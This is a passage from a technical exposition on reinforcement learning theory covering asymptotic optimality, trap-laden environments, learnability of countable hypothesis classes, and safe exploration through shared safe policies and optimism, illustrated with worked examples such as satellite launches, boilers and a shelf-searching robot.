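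Let μ be the true environment and ρ the hypothesis the agent has drawn. The μ-optimal policy would earn nearly the same in μ as in ρ, and so would the ρ-optimal policy, which the agent is following. In ρ, the ρ-optimal policy earns at least as much as the μ-optimal one. It must therefore earn nearly as much as the μ-optimal policy in μ.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it commits to a plan for too long. In a counterexample by Leike and colleagues, the agent keeps drawing hypotheses under which a detour has recently started to give reward. After its first step on the detour, it would do better to turn back, but it continues with its plan. The resulting gap from the optimal value is at least (γ − γ²)/2, about 0.005 for γ = 0.99, and it recurs infinitely often.

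In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed a policy that meets the strong standard in all computable environments, including random ones. Lattimore and Hutter had proved that no deterministic policy can do this, but a random policy can let its probability of exploring go to zero and still explore infinitely often, for instance with probability 1/t at step t.

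Their agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy. At every step it also considers "expeditions" of every length m, each being the m-step plan from which it expects to learn most. It measures learning by how far its probabilities for the hypotheses would move. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain }

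where η is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from summing to more than 1. The agent also considers expeditions that it could have begun up to m − 1 steps ago, so it always has some chance of completing one. But it decides afresh at each step whether to go on, which avoids the long commitments that cost Thompson sampling the strong guarantee.

The proof relies on the agent's prior having finite entropy, which means the agent has only a finite number of bits to learn. The expected information gain from every expedition must therefore go to zero, and the probability of exploring goes to zero with it. When the agent would learn almost nothing from even the most informative m-step plan, its predictions for every m-step plan are nearly right. The plan that looks best over the next m steps is then nearly the best one.

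This last inference needs a bounded horizon. For every ε there must be a single number m such that, at every step, the next m steps carry all but a share ε of the remaining discount weight. Geometric discounting satisfies this. If the agent grows more patient over time, its horizon may grow faster than its knowledge, and Cohen and colleagues suspect that no policy would then meet the strong standard in all computable environments. This is a problem for anyone who also wants low regret, because growing patience is what lets ordinary environments meet the recoverability condition of Leike and colleagues.

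### Why the agent has to try the trap

Lattimore and Hutter raise the obvious objection themselves: an agent that deliberately enters a "hell" it can't leave counts as optimal. They regard this as an unavoidable consequence of learning in environments with traps.

But a policy that meets the standard may also have to enter the trap. Suppose pressing button A pays 0.9 at every step and changes nothing, while pressing B leads to a reward of 0 forever in one environment and 1 forever in another. The two environments look identical until the agent presses B, so if it had some chance of never pressing B in the first, it would have the same chance in the second, where its gap would then stay at 0.1 or more forever. A policy that is even weakly asymptotically optimal in both environments must therefore press B with probability 1 in both, and in the first it gives up 0.9 per step for good. An agent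 that gave the second environment a probability of 1% would be foolish to press B, because it would expect only 0.01 per step from doing so, compared with 0.9 from pressing A.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that this happens in general when the class contains all computable environments. Their one assumption about the true environment, which they call No Heaven, is that the upper limit of the agent's value V(π, μ, hₜ) as t grows is below the maximum of 1 with probability 1. The agent may still receive the maximal reward infinitely often, as long as it does not come to expect nearly maximal rewards over most of its horizon.

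The theorem applies to any event, such as the agent's destruction. An event is accessible infinitely often if there is a computable plan and a recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring, such that following the plan for k steps from that situation causes the event with probability greater than ε, for some fixed k and ε > 0. Under the No Heaven assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense. The theorem also holds for a weakly optimal agent, except that the situation must recur in a positive share of all steps.

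Most of the argument is a proof of the "Try Everything" lemma. By this lemma, if a recognisable situation recurs infinitely often, a strongly optimal agent carries out every computable plan of m steps from that situation infinitely often.

Suppose a plan has one step, and the agent takes that step only n − 1 times. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent takes the step for the n-th time, then gives the maximal reward forever. A program could simulate this environment, so it belongs to the class. The agent never triggers the change, so it sees and does the same things in both environments. But in the second one, it is one action away from a value of 1 every time the situation recurs, while its own value stays below 1 by assumption. The gap does not vanish, which contradicts strong optimality.

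The argument extends to longer plans by induction. If the agent completes the first m − 1 steps of an m-step plan infinitely often, then it is infinitely often one action away from completing the plan, and the same invented environment shows that it can't decline that action forever.

The theorem follows from two cases. If destruction is accessible infinitely often, the agent carries out the dangerous plan infinitely often, and its probability of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which goes to zero as N grows. Otherwise, destruction eventually stops being accessible. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated because in the real world it would have lost most of its ordinary abilities, though they concede that the word does not fit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. They add that Thompson sampling, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner and a related agent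 try everything even where the No Heaven assumption fails.

The theorem does not establish when the disaster will happen, and whether it applies depends on the size of the class of environments. For every dangerous plan, the proof needs a hypothesis under which the next attempt leads to paradise. If the designer could rule out those hypotheses, the agent could avoid the plan, but an agent that must take every computable environment seriously cannot.

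Relaxing the standard slightly helps only agents that are already close to optimal. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves a strong guarantee that requires the gap to fall only to some fixed ε. With ε = 0.1, the agent in the button example may stay with A. If A gave a reward of 0.5, the agent would still have to press B.

### A guarantee based on the worst history

*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* gives another weakened standard, based on undiscounted average reward. For each history h that can occur in environment ν, let V*(ν, h) be the best long-run average that the agent can still attain with certainty after h. The worst-case optimal value W*(ν) is the greatest lower bound of V*(ν, h) over these histories. This is the average that the agent can still attain however badly it has behaved.

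The first part of Theorem 6 states that every countable class of worst-case value-stable environments has a policy whose average reward has a lower limit of at least W*(ν) in each environment ν. Worst-case value-stability is value-stability with a lower benchmark, in that a latecomer must be able to keep up with rewards that average W*(ν) instead of the best value. The second part requires only that some policy attains the best upper limit with certainty after every history, but it guarantees only that the upper limit of the average reward reaches the corresponding worst-case value. The proofs reuse the policies described earlier for value-stable and recoverable environments, except that the agent updates its targets after each step to the best value still within reach.

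In one possible history of the two-button problem, the agent presses the wrong button, after which the best average it can achieve is 0. W* is therefore 0 in both environments, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

| Standard | Policies that meet it with two buttons | Policies that meet it if the agent can also wait |
|---|---|---|
| Sublinear regret | None | None |
| Strong or weak asymptotic optimality | All | All that are certain to press a button eventually |
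| Average reward of at least W* | All | All, even one that waits forever |

In the version with unequal stakes, a wrong press loses all the reward in μ₁ but only a hundredth of it in μ₂, so W* is 0 in μ₁ and 0.99 in μ₂. Pressing A is the prudent choice, because pressing B risks all the reward to gain a hundredth of it. Yet both choices meet the standard in both environments, and both are asymptotically optimal, so neither this standard nor asymptotic optimality gives any reason to prefer A.

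The worst-case guarantee is useful only if the agent can still get some reward after falling into any trap. If the worst trap permanently lowers the best achievable average reward from 1 to 0.6, the theorem guarantees 0.6, even if the agent has to learn how to get it after falling in. If the agent can reach even one state with no reward and no exit, the guarantee drops to zero.

### What defenders say the standards are good for

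In 2019, Cohen and colleagues defended asymptotic optimality as the part of the learning problem that remains possible despite traps. Even where an agent cannot achieve low regret, we can still ask it to make the best of its situation by eventually finding the optimal policy. But Leike recounts a theorem by Laurent Orseau that no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, because at some point the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and stops exploring.

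By 2020, Cohen and colleagues thought such a failure might be reasonable. In their example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, and a second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 afterwards. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the second action always gives 0, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If it tries at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action will always give 0 rises to 102/103, and the expected value of another attempt is at most about 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 from the safe action. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore stops trying the second action and accepts a small chance of missing a better reward forever.

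Asymptotic optimality is also useful as the condition on the agent in the regret theorem for recoverable environments. Leike and colleagues prove this theorem for every policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean, not just for Thompson sampling. Because the theorem's condition on the environment is separate, a proof that an agent is asymptotically optimal remains useful whether or not its environment has traps.

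Cohen and colleagues are only partly right to call asymptotic optimality much weaker than sublinear regret, because an agent can have sublinear regret without being asymptotically optimal in the strong sense or in mean. Suppose an agent has two arms that pay 0 and 1, and it pulls the bad one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After a million steps its regret is only 20. But at each of those steps its value is at least 1 − γ below the optimal value, so the gap never settles to zero, as both kinds of optimality require.

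The standard also applies to games, where the other players are part of each agent's environment. Leike proves that agents based on Thompson sampling, with a suitable class of hypotheses, come to play approximate Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain much by changing its policy alone. *A Model-Free Universal AI* similarly concludes that each of its agents eventually responds almost optimally to the others. These results share the standard's weakness. If an opponent cooperates only until it is first betrayed, an agent that betrays it once while exploring will learn to respond optimally to permanent hostility.

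None of these guarantees limits what the agent loses while it is learning. Leike and colleagues describe a set of bandits in which one arm always pays 1 − ε, one of n others pays 1, and the rest pay 0. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first arm and loses 1 unit over 1,000 steps. Thompson sampling searches for the arm that pays 1 and loses about 500 units. Cohen and colleagues concluded in 2020 that research on safe exploration needs a different goal, and proposed an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and in the long run does at least as well as the mentor.

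## Countable classes for which no single policy succeeds

In the two-button problem, there are only two environments, and every policy fails in at least one of them. In some infinite classes, even countable ones, any finite set of the hypotheses is easy to learn, but no single policy learns them all. Many of these countable classes become learnable once the agent knows how long it will run.

### An unknown fatal day

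Suppose an agent has a satellite to launch. Each day it can wait, for a reward of 0, or launch, for a reward of 1 on that day and every later day. In environment μᵢ, however, launching on day i destroys the satellite, and the reward is 0 forever after. The class contains one such environment for every positive integer i. The agent cannot learn which environment it is in by waiting, because waiting gives the same observations and a reward of 0 in all of them.

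Each environment here is easy on its own. It is a finite MDP with one state for each day up to i, one for all later days, one for success and one for failure. An agent that knows i launches on day 1, or on day 2 if i is 1. In the savings example, by contrast, even an agent that knew its environment had no good time to act.

A single policy also succeeds on any finite subclass. With n hypotheses, at least one of the first n + 1 days is not fatal under any of them. A policy that launches on the first such day has regret at most n in every environment in the subclass, at every horizon.

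In the whole class, every day is fatal in some environment. Take any policy, possibly a random one, and let pᵢ be the probability that it launches on day i. These probabilities are the same in every environment, since the agent sees no difference before it launches. If they are all zero, the agent never launches and its regret is about T everywhere. Otherwise some pᵢ is positive, and in μᵢ the agent loses everything with that probability:

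Reg(π, μᵢ, T) ≥ pᵢ(T − 1)

The regret is linear, so no single policy learns the class.

The loss can still be very small. If the agent picks its launch day at random from the first thousand days, it loses at most a thousandth of the long-run reward in any environment. A wider range makes the loss smaller, but no policy reduces it to exactly zero in every environment, so the class is unlearnable.

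Now suppose the agent knows T and launches on day √T, rounded up. If T is a million, it launches on day 1,000. Its regret is then at most 999 in every environment except μ₁₀₀₀, where it loses everything. For any fixed i, the launch falls on day i only when √T rounds up to i, so once T is larger than i², the regret in μᵢ is at most √T. The class is therefore learnable when the horizon is known.

Randomising removes even the coincidence. If the agent draws its launch day from the first n days, it waits (n − 1)/2 days on average and hits the fatal day with probability at most 1/n. Its regret is then at most

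(n − 1)/2 + T/n

in every environment at once. The best n is near √(2T), which gives a regret of about 1,414 for a million days.

### Finite subclasses settle the matter when the horizon is known

The square-root rule is an instance of a general theorem that a countable class is learnable with a known horizon exactly when every finite subclass is. If the class is learnable, so is every finite subclass, because the same policies work for it. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, states the converse for discounted rewards. The proof also works for a horizon of T steps.

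Let μ₁, μ₂, … be the environments. For each k, some family of policies, one for each horizon, has sublinear regret in all of μ₁, …, μₖ. Since there are finitely many of these environments, there is a threshold Tₖ such that the family's regret is at most T/k in all of them at every horizon T ≥ Tₖ. We can choose the thresholds so that T₁ < T₂ < …. An agent with horizon T finds the largest k for which Tₖ ≤ T and uses the k-th family's policy for that horizon.

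For any environment μⱼ, once T reaches Tⱼ, the agent's chosen subclass includes μⱼ and the agent's average loss per step in μⱼ is at most 1/k. As T grows, k grows without limit, so the average loss goes to zero.

In the launch class, the k-th policy launches on day k + 1 and has regret at most k. This is at most T/k when T ≥ k², so we can take Tₖ = k². The agent in the proof then launches on day ⌊√T⌋ + 1, which is essentially the rule above.

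The theorem requires every finite subclass to be learnable, and checking only the small ones is not enough. Suppose a panel has n buttons, and in environment i, button i is fatal and every other button gives reward 1 forever. If we leave out one environment, pressing its button gives zero regret in all the others. With all n environments included, at least one button has probability at least 1/n of being pressed (an agent that might never press any button does worse), so the agent's expected regret over T steps is at least T/n in some environment. For n = 3, every pair of environments is learnable, but all three together are not.

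The theorem also gives no rate of learning, because the thresholds Tₖ may grow arbitrarily fast. For finitely many hypotheses and a suitable advisor, Kosoy bounds the discounted regret by a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4). When she uses the theorem to extend this result to countably many hypotheses, she shows only that the regret goes to zero in each environment.

Some countable classes can be learned, but not at a uniform rate. Each environment has a time after which the agent has essentially learned it, but no single time works for all of them. Suppose the agent must predict a sequence of zeros and ones that contains only finitely many ones. An agent that always guesses 0 makes finitely many mistakes in each environment, so one policy learns the class. But the first T digits can be any string. If a fair coin chose them, any policy would get half of them wrong on average, so for every T there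 is some environment where the policy makes at least T/2 mistakes among the first T digits.

The same gap appears in other branches of learning theory, such as language generation, where a learner sees strings from an unknown language and must produce new valid ones. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) describes a countable class for which one generator eventually produces only valid strings, whichever language is true. Yet at every horizon T, the worst case over the class is T mistakes out of T.

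*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses nonuniform learnability, the corresponding notion for statistical classification, in which the amount of data needed may depend on which hypothesis is true. The classes with this property are exactly the countable unions of classes that are learnable at a uniform rate. The paper expresses doubt that so weak a notion is useful. The same doubt applies to agents, since someone who knows T but not the environment can't tell whether T is long enough. But it doesn't apply to the launch class, where the random launch day gives one bound for all environments.

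The comparison also suggests how to extend the theorem beyond countable classes. The proof needs a growing sequence of subclasses, each with a regret bound that holds for every environment in the subclass, but the subclasses can be infinite. For example, UCRL2 has such a bound for the communicating MDPs with a fixed set of actions, at most k states and a diameter of at most k. The union of these subclasses over all k is therefore learnable with a known horizon, even though it is uncountable.

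Without such bounds, the theorem fails for uncountable classes. The standard counterexample, Claim 12 of *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, is the prediction problem in which every infinite sequence of zeros and ones is a hypothesis. For any finite set of n sequences, an agent that follows the first sequence on its list that fits what it has seen makes at most n − 1 mistakes. In the full class, every deterministic policy gets every prediction wrong on some sequence.

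A random policy can get half its predictions right by tossing a coin, but it can't do better throughout the class, even if it knows T. If a fair coin generates the sequence, the average regret per step is 1/2 at every horizon, whatever policies the designer has prepared. If the regret per step went to zero on each sequence, its average over all sequences would go to zero too. So the class is not learnable in either sense, even though every finite subclass is.

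### Slow recovery can be enough to defeat a policy

The launch class has traps, since an agent that launches on the wrong day loses all future reward. Ryabko and Hutter prove in Proposition 11 that an agent can fail even without traps, just because it takes too long to recover.

The proposition's class extends the one from Claim 13. In that class, action a always gives reward 1. In environment νₛ, action b gives reward 2 only after the agent has taken a at least s times and has taken b more times in a row than it has taken a in total. A single policy can learn those environments, but the proposition's class also includes ν₀, in which b never gives a reward.

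The agent can always recover. In ν₀ it only has to go back to a, and in νₛ it can still unlock the higher reward, but too slowly to satisfy value-stability.

Suppose some policy achieved the best long-run average reward, 2, in each of ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on. Until b first pays, νₛ is indistinguishable from ν₀, so the policy acts the same way in both. For every s, it must therefore reach a point in ν₀ where it has taken a at least s times and has just taken b more times in a row than it has taken a in total. More than half of its steps have then paid nothing, so its average reward is below 1/2. Since this happens for every s, its average in ν₀ falls below 1/2 infinitely often, whereas always taking a would give an average of 1.

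Each test of b must last as many steps as the agent has already taken. The reward lost to a single test matters less and less over time. But the agent can never rule out the environments with larger s, so it must keep testing, and at the end of each test, half of all its steps so far have gone to that test. In a finite subclass, the agent can avoid this problem by taking a until it has reached the largest s, running one test and then testing no more. Ryabko and Hutter use the same class to show that the probability bound φ in the definition of value-stability must not depend on the history.

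If the agent knows T, one test is again enough. The agent takes a for √T steps, then b for √T + 1 steps, and stays with b only if b has given a reward. For T = 1,000,000, it loses 1,001 in ν₀. In νₛ with s up to 1,000, it earns 1 for the first thousand steps, 0 for the next thousand and 2 from then on, so it loses at most 3,000. It misses the higher reward if s is above 1,000, but for any fixed s it finds that reward once T reaches s². The class is therefore learnable when the horizon is known, with regret on the order of √T.

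Proposition 11 concerns the average reward that the agent actually receives, and Ryabko and Hutter consider only deterministic policies. If we measure expected regret instead, a randomized policy can learn the class without knowing T. The agent normally takes a. At each step 2ʲ, it starts a test with probability 1/j. In the test, it takes b one more time than it has so far taken a, and it switches to b permanently if b gives a reward. A test begun at step 2ʲ lasts at most 2ʲ steps. In ν₀, the expected regret up to step T is therefore at most the sum of 2ʲ/j over all j with 2ʲ ≤ T, which grows like T/log T. For the first million steps, this sum is about 59,000.

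In νₛ, the agent is certain to run a successful test eventually, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. The probability that it has not done so by step T falls like 1/log T, so the regret is sublinear there too. The average reward it actually receives in ν₀ still drops below 1/2 infinitely often, but the drops become so rare that one is unlikely to be under way at any given late step.

No similar method works for the launch class. A test that lasts t steps and happens with probability q adds qt to the expected regret, and the agent can keep this small by lowering q for longer tests. But a launch that is fatal with probability q adds q times the number of steps remaining, so the regret stays linear unless q is exactly zero.

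### Opportunities that unlock

These classes are made to order. Lattimore and Hutter ask the question for a natural countable class, all deterministic computable environments. Since this class contains the two button environments, low regret is impossible from the start. They therefore use the more forgiving standard of asymptotic optimality, which judges the agent from the history it has reached. By this standard the launch class is trivial, because any policy that is certain to launch meets it. Their Theorem 8 shows that the larger class still causes trouble:

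| Part | Standard | Discount weights | Policies that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong | Any computable weights | All deterministic policies |
| 2 | Weak | Any computable weights | All computable deterministic policies |
| 3 | Weak | γₖ = 1/(k(k + 1)) | All deterministic policies |

The proof of part 1 uses two actions, up and down. In environment μ, up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0. With γ = 0.99, the next 29 steps always carry just over a quarter of the remaining weight. If a policy chooses down for 29 steps in a row, its value at the start of that run is at most 3/8, when it could have been 1/2. A strongly optimal policy can do this only finitely often in μ, so after some step N it never chooses down 29 times in a row.

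Now let ν be an environment that behaves like μ, except that a run of 29 downs begun after step N unlocks a better reward: from then on, down pays 1. The policy never makes such a run, so it sees in ν exactly what it sees in μ, and its value stays at 1/2 or less. An agent that took down at every step would soon unlock the reward and would have a value of at least 3/4. The gap therefore stays at 1/4 or more forever. Since N is just a number, a program can simulate ν, and ν belongs to the class. (The discount weights must be computable so that the program can work out how long a run has to be.)

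The date N corresponds to the fatal launch day. Because infinitely many dates are possible, the agent has to keep making runs forever, which a deterministic agent cannot do under the strong standard. If only finitely many dates were possible, the agent could make one run after the last of them and then stop.

A random agent can keep exploring without ever being likely to explore soon. Suppose it takes down at step t with probability t^(−1/29) until it finds that down is rewarded. The probability that it takes down 29 times in a row from step t is about 1/t, and since these probabilities add up to infinity, it is certain to complete such a run after N. Yet the probability of down at any one step goes to zero, and so does the gap in μ. The probability of down falls very slowly, reaching one in ten only at step 10²⁹. Leike and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that part 1 does not rule out random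 policies, and the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner of Cohen and colleagues is a random policy that succeeds when the horizon is bounded.

Part 3 is about an agent with an unbounded horizon. If step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the weight remaining at step t is 1/t, and half of it falls on the next t steps. The agent therefore looks about 1,000 steps ahead at step 1,000 and about a million steps ahead at step 1,000,000.

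Let up pay 1/2 and down pay 1/4. If a policy takes down at every step from t to 2t, its value is below 7/16 during the first half of that run. This lowers its average value over the first 2t steps by at least 1/64, so a weakly optimal policy can make only finitely many such runs. Lattimore and Hutter again build an environment in which down would pay 1 after one more such run, begun after the policy's last. An agent that always took down would have a value of about 5/8, since half the weight falls on steps that pay 1/4 and half on steps that pay 1. The policy never gets more than 1/2, so a gap of about 1/8 remains at every step.

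As in Proposition 11, the obstacle is that a useful test takes as long as the agent's whole past. The regret theorem of Leike and colleagues requires a horizon that grows more slowly than t for the same reason. Otherwise the agent might repeatedly spend a fixed share of its time exploring. Lattimore and Hutter expected part 3 to extend to other computable weights under which the horizon grows at least in proportion to t. For slower growth, Leike and colleagues cite the agent BayesExp, which adds phases of information-gathering to Bayes-optimal behaviour and is weakly optimal, even in random environments.

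Randomising helps against this construction too, provided the agent does not commit to a full run. The agent can start taking down at every step 2ʲ and stop at each later step with probability (ln j)/2ʲ, or at step 2ʲ⁺¹ at the latest. It completes the run with probability about 1/j, so it is certain to unlock the reward eventually. But at any point in a run, it expects to continue for only about 2ʲ/ln j more steps, a shrinking share of its horizon, so the gap in the environment without a hidden reward goes to zero. Near step one million, where j is 20, an average run covers about a third of the full length, and one run in 20 is complete.

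This policy handles only unlocking environments. Thompson sampling remains asymptotically optimal in mean for the whole class, even with the weights in part 3, because the theorem of Leike and colleagues has no condition on the horizon.

Part 2 does not depend on horizons. If a program can compute what a deterministic policy will do, another program can simulate an environment that gives a reward of 0 for the action the policy chooses and 1 for the other action. The policy always gets 0 when it could get 1 at every step, so its gap is always 1. The same construction produces the sequence that defeats a deterministic predictor in Claim 12, except that here the sequence is computable whenever the predictor is.

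The obstacle here is computability, since some deterministic policies meet the weak standard under geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal policy tosses coins to decide when and how to explore, but they explain that a fixed sequence can replace the coins if it passes every computable test of randomness. The resulting policy is deterministic but not computable.

Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with access to a random number generator could be weakly optimal, and thought it unlikely. A small change to their proof rules out every policy whose action probabilities are computable. In the changed proof, the environment computes the probability that the policy chooses "up", to within 0.1, and gives a reward of 1 for whichever action appears less likely. The policy receives at most 0.6 per step on average when it could receive 1, so the gap is always at least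 0.4. This also rules out any program that tosses fresh coins at each step and always reaches a decision, because its action probabilities are computable.

How much this matters depends on whether such contrary environments are plausible. Lattimore and Hutter note that the environment in part 2 is about as complex as the policy it defeats, and doubt that the world is adversarial in this way. They add that if the environment contains other learning agents, the agent and its environment might keep surpassing each other in complexity without limit. A program can succeed in a smaller class if another program can list all the environments in it. Their example is the class of finite MDPs with deterministic transitions and rational rewards, for which their exploring policy needs only an ordinary program and a source of random numbers.

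## Classes whose hypotheses share safe behaviour

Many classes of environments with traps have a shared safe policy, meaning one that keeps the optimal long-run reward within reach in every environment of the class. For example, an agent with a satellite to launch can always wait another day, and waiting does no lasting harm whichever launch day would be fatal. Similarly, a doctor can continue standard care, and a new employee can copy a colleague. Following the safe policy keeps the agent out of the traps for now, which may give it time to find out where they are.

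### Safety without information

A shared safe policy gives the agent time, but time alone doesn't make a class learnable. In the two-button problem, waiting is safe in both environments because each step of it loses at most one step's reward. But the agent learns nothing about the buttons by waiting, so the class is still unlearnable.

Waiting is an extreme case of an uninformative action. *Thompson Sampling for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes with Uninformative Actions* (Gimelfarb and Kim, 2023) calls an action informative in a given state if any two hypotheses give different probabilities to what happens next. Holding back can prevent an agent from learning whether it needs to hold back, as in the paper's examples from business. When a shop keeps little stock and sells out, its owner doesn't learn how many more customers would have bought something. When a server closes its queue,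 there is no record of who would have joined.

### Exploring safely, then committing

A shared safe policy is useful when following it helps distinguish the hypotheses. Suppose an operator can run a boiler at low pressure, which earns 1/2 a day, or at one of two high settings. One high setting earns 1 a day, and the other bursts the boiler, which then never earns anything again. The boiler's alloy determines which high setting is fatal and whether small leaks occur at low pressure on 60% of days or 40%. Low pressure is safe with either alloy, and each day at low pressure provides a little evidence about which alloy the boiler is made of.

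In general, let σ be the shared safe policy and N the number of environments in the class. For the proof, delay must be cheap and evidence must keep coming. Delay is cheap if an agent that follows σ for n steps and then learns the true environment μ can still expect a total of at least Best(μ, T) − n − K, where K is a constant. In finite MDPs, some K always works. Evidence keeps coming if there is a number ρ < 1 such that, for every two environments μ and ν and after every history that σ can produce in both,

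Σ √( μ(x) · ν(x) ) ≤ ρ

Here x runs over everything the agent might see next, and μ(x) and ν(x) are its probabilities in the two environments. The sum measures how much the two predictions overlap, from 0 if they have no outcome in common to 1 if they are identical. It is always 1 for waiting in the two-button problem.

The agent follows σ for n steps, picks the environment under which its observations were most probable, and acts optimally for that environment from then on. Let μ be the true environment and ν a rival, and let R be the probability of the history under ν divided by its probability under μ. The expected value of √R starts at 1. Each step multiplies it by at most ρ, because the average of √(ν(x)/μ(x)) under μ is the overlap, so after n steps it is at most ρⁿ. The agent can prefer ν to μ only if √R is at least 1, and by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most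 ρⁿ. With N − 1 rivals, the agent picks a wrong environment with probability at most (N − 1)ρⁿ.

Now let n be ln((N − 1)T) / ln(1/ρ), rounded up. The probability of a wrong choice is then at most 1/T. A wrong choice costs at most T, so such mistakes add at most 1 to the expected regret. In every environment μ of the class,

Reg(π, μ, T) ≤ n + K + 1

Since n grows only like log T, the class is learnable with a known horizon.

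For the boiler, the overlap is 2√0.24, or about 0.98. With a horizon of a million days, the agent runs at low pressure for 677 days and loses half a unit per day, so its regret is at most about 340. If it guessed a high setting on the first day or stayed at low pressure forever, its regret would be 500,000 in at least one of the two environments. Squaring the horizon only doubles the exploration, to 1,354 days. The agent can do better by ending exploration as soon as the odds between the two alloys reach a million to one, which takes about 175 days on average.

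These results depend on the leaks continuing. If leaks could occur only in the first week, the best guess after seven days would be wrong 29% of the time, and a longer horizon would not lower that rate.

They also depend on a known horizon. Any finite record of leaks is possible with either alloy, so a single policy for an endless future would have to stay at low pressure forever to rule out bursting the boiler. If the safe policy could identify the alloy with certainty, a single policy would be enough.

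An agent doesn't always have to tell the hypotheses apart. If there are finitely many possible fatal days, it can launch the satellite on a day that is safe under every hypothesis, without first learning anything. Informative safe behaviour is therefore sufficient for learning a finite class, but not necessary.

### Kosoy's objection

Kosoy has pointed out that requiring a base policy that stays out of traps is not very restrictive. If a class is learnable, some learning algorithm has low regret in every environment in the class, so that algorithm must avoid costly traps and can itself serve as the base policy. In the satellite example, launching on a day known to be safe is both a shared safe policy and the solution to the problem. The condition by itself therefore rules out no learnable class and explains little about what makes a class learnable.

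Kosoy adds that the condition becomes more interesting if the base policy has to be simple, for instance if its computation is limited. Running at low pressure, waiting, and always asking a mentor are all simple policies. One can check that such a policy is safe in each environment without first solving the learning problem. In the boiler example, staying at low pressure forever has linear regret, so the agent's low regret comes from what it learns rather than from the base policy.

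However, computation may not be the right measure of simplicity. In the corridor with a thousand doors, a policy that lists the safe handle for each door would satisfy a limit on running time, since it only has to read the next entry. But the list has a thousand entries, and someone must already know them. A limit on the length of the policy's description would exclude this policy.

### Mutual safety and optimism

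With the boiler, the agent can't safely try out its hypotheses, because the best setting under each is fatal under the other. In some other classes, the agent can act on a wrong guess and lose only time. A class has mutual safety if each hypothesis's optimal policy is safe under all the other hypotheses. Each of these policies is then a shared safe policy, so mutual safety is a stronger condition than the existence of a single shared safe policy. Under mutual safety, the agent needs no separate period of exploration.

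The environments may still contain traps. Suppose a robot has to find the one shelf out of 100 that dispenses parts, where it earns a reward of 1 per step. It can reach any shelf in at most 10 steps and needs one more to test it. The building also has an open stairwell, and a fall would destroy the robot. These environments are not recoverable, and their diameter is infinite. But under every hypothesis the best plan is to go to some shelf and stay there, so the robot never has a reason to approach the stairs.

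A suitable learning rule is to follow the most optimistic hypothesis that the evidence has not refuted. Sunehag and Hutter (2015) analyse this rule for agents that discount the future in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*. Under mutual safety, a similar argument bounds undiscounted regret.

Take a class of N deterministic environments, and let g(ν) be the best long-run average reward in environment ν. Assume that after any history the learner can create, every surviving hypothesis ν has a policy that would earn at least n·g(ν) − L in ν over the next n steps, for every n. The constant L limits how much reward the learner's earlier actions can forfeit. Assume also that Best(μ, T) is at most T·g(μ) + L′ for some constant L′. This rules out environments like the savings example, where the best plan depends heavily on the horizon.

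The agent picks the surviving hypothesis ν with the largest g(ν) and follows ν's policy until an observation or reward contradicts ν, then picks again. Suppose the contradiction comes at the nth step of following ν. Every earlier observation and reward matched ν, so the agent earned at least (n − 1)·g(ν) − L. The true environment μ always survives, so g(ν) is at least g(μ). Since g(μ) is at most 1, the agent earned at least n·g(μ) − L − 1.

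The evidence can refute at most N − 1 hypotheses, so the agent follows at most N in all. Adding up the losses gives

Reg(π, μ, T) ≤ N·L + (N − 1) + L′

Neither the bound nor the rule depends on T, so a single policy learns the class. For the robot, N is 100, L is 10 and L′ is 0, so the regret is at most 1,099 steps over any horizon. An unlucky search can take that long, with 11 steps for each of the 99 wrong shelves and 10 more to reach the right one. Over a million steps, a regret of 1,099 steps is about 0.1% of the reward.

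The proof works because an agent that acts on an optimistic hypothesis either sees it contradicted and learns something, or gets the predicted reward, which is at least as much as it could get in the true environment. A hypothesis that underestimates the available reward can be false and never be contradicted. Suppose the first shelf provides half a part per step and the second a whole part. An agent that believes the second shelf is empty could stay at the first one forever without seeing any evidence against that belief.

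Optimism also makes the guarantee fragile. Suppose the class also includes a hypothesis under which the robot receives a reward of 2 per step at the bottom of the stairs. The robot tests this hypothesis first, and if it is false, the robot is destroyed. The bound no longer applies, because the new hypothesis's optimal policy leads into a trap under all the others. A designer who wants mutual safety must therefore exclude every false hypothesis of high reward that an agent could test only by risking destruction.

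Thompson sampling needs the same kind of protection, because it also acts on hypotheses that may be false. If a hypothesis's optimal policy is fatal and its probability stays at 5% over ten draws, the agent has about a 40% chance of dying.

### How many mistakes an optimist makes

The regret bound grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses, and Sunehag and Hutter note that no rule avoids this in general for their error bounds. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an example in which an agent must enter a binary password. A wrong password does little harm, since it only sends the agent back to the beginning. But there are more than a million possible 20-digit passwords, and the agent has to try about half of them on average.

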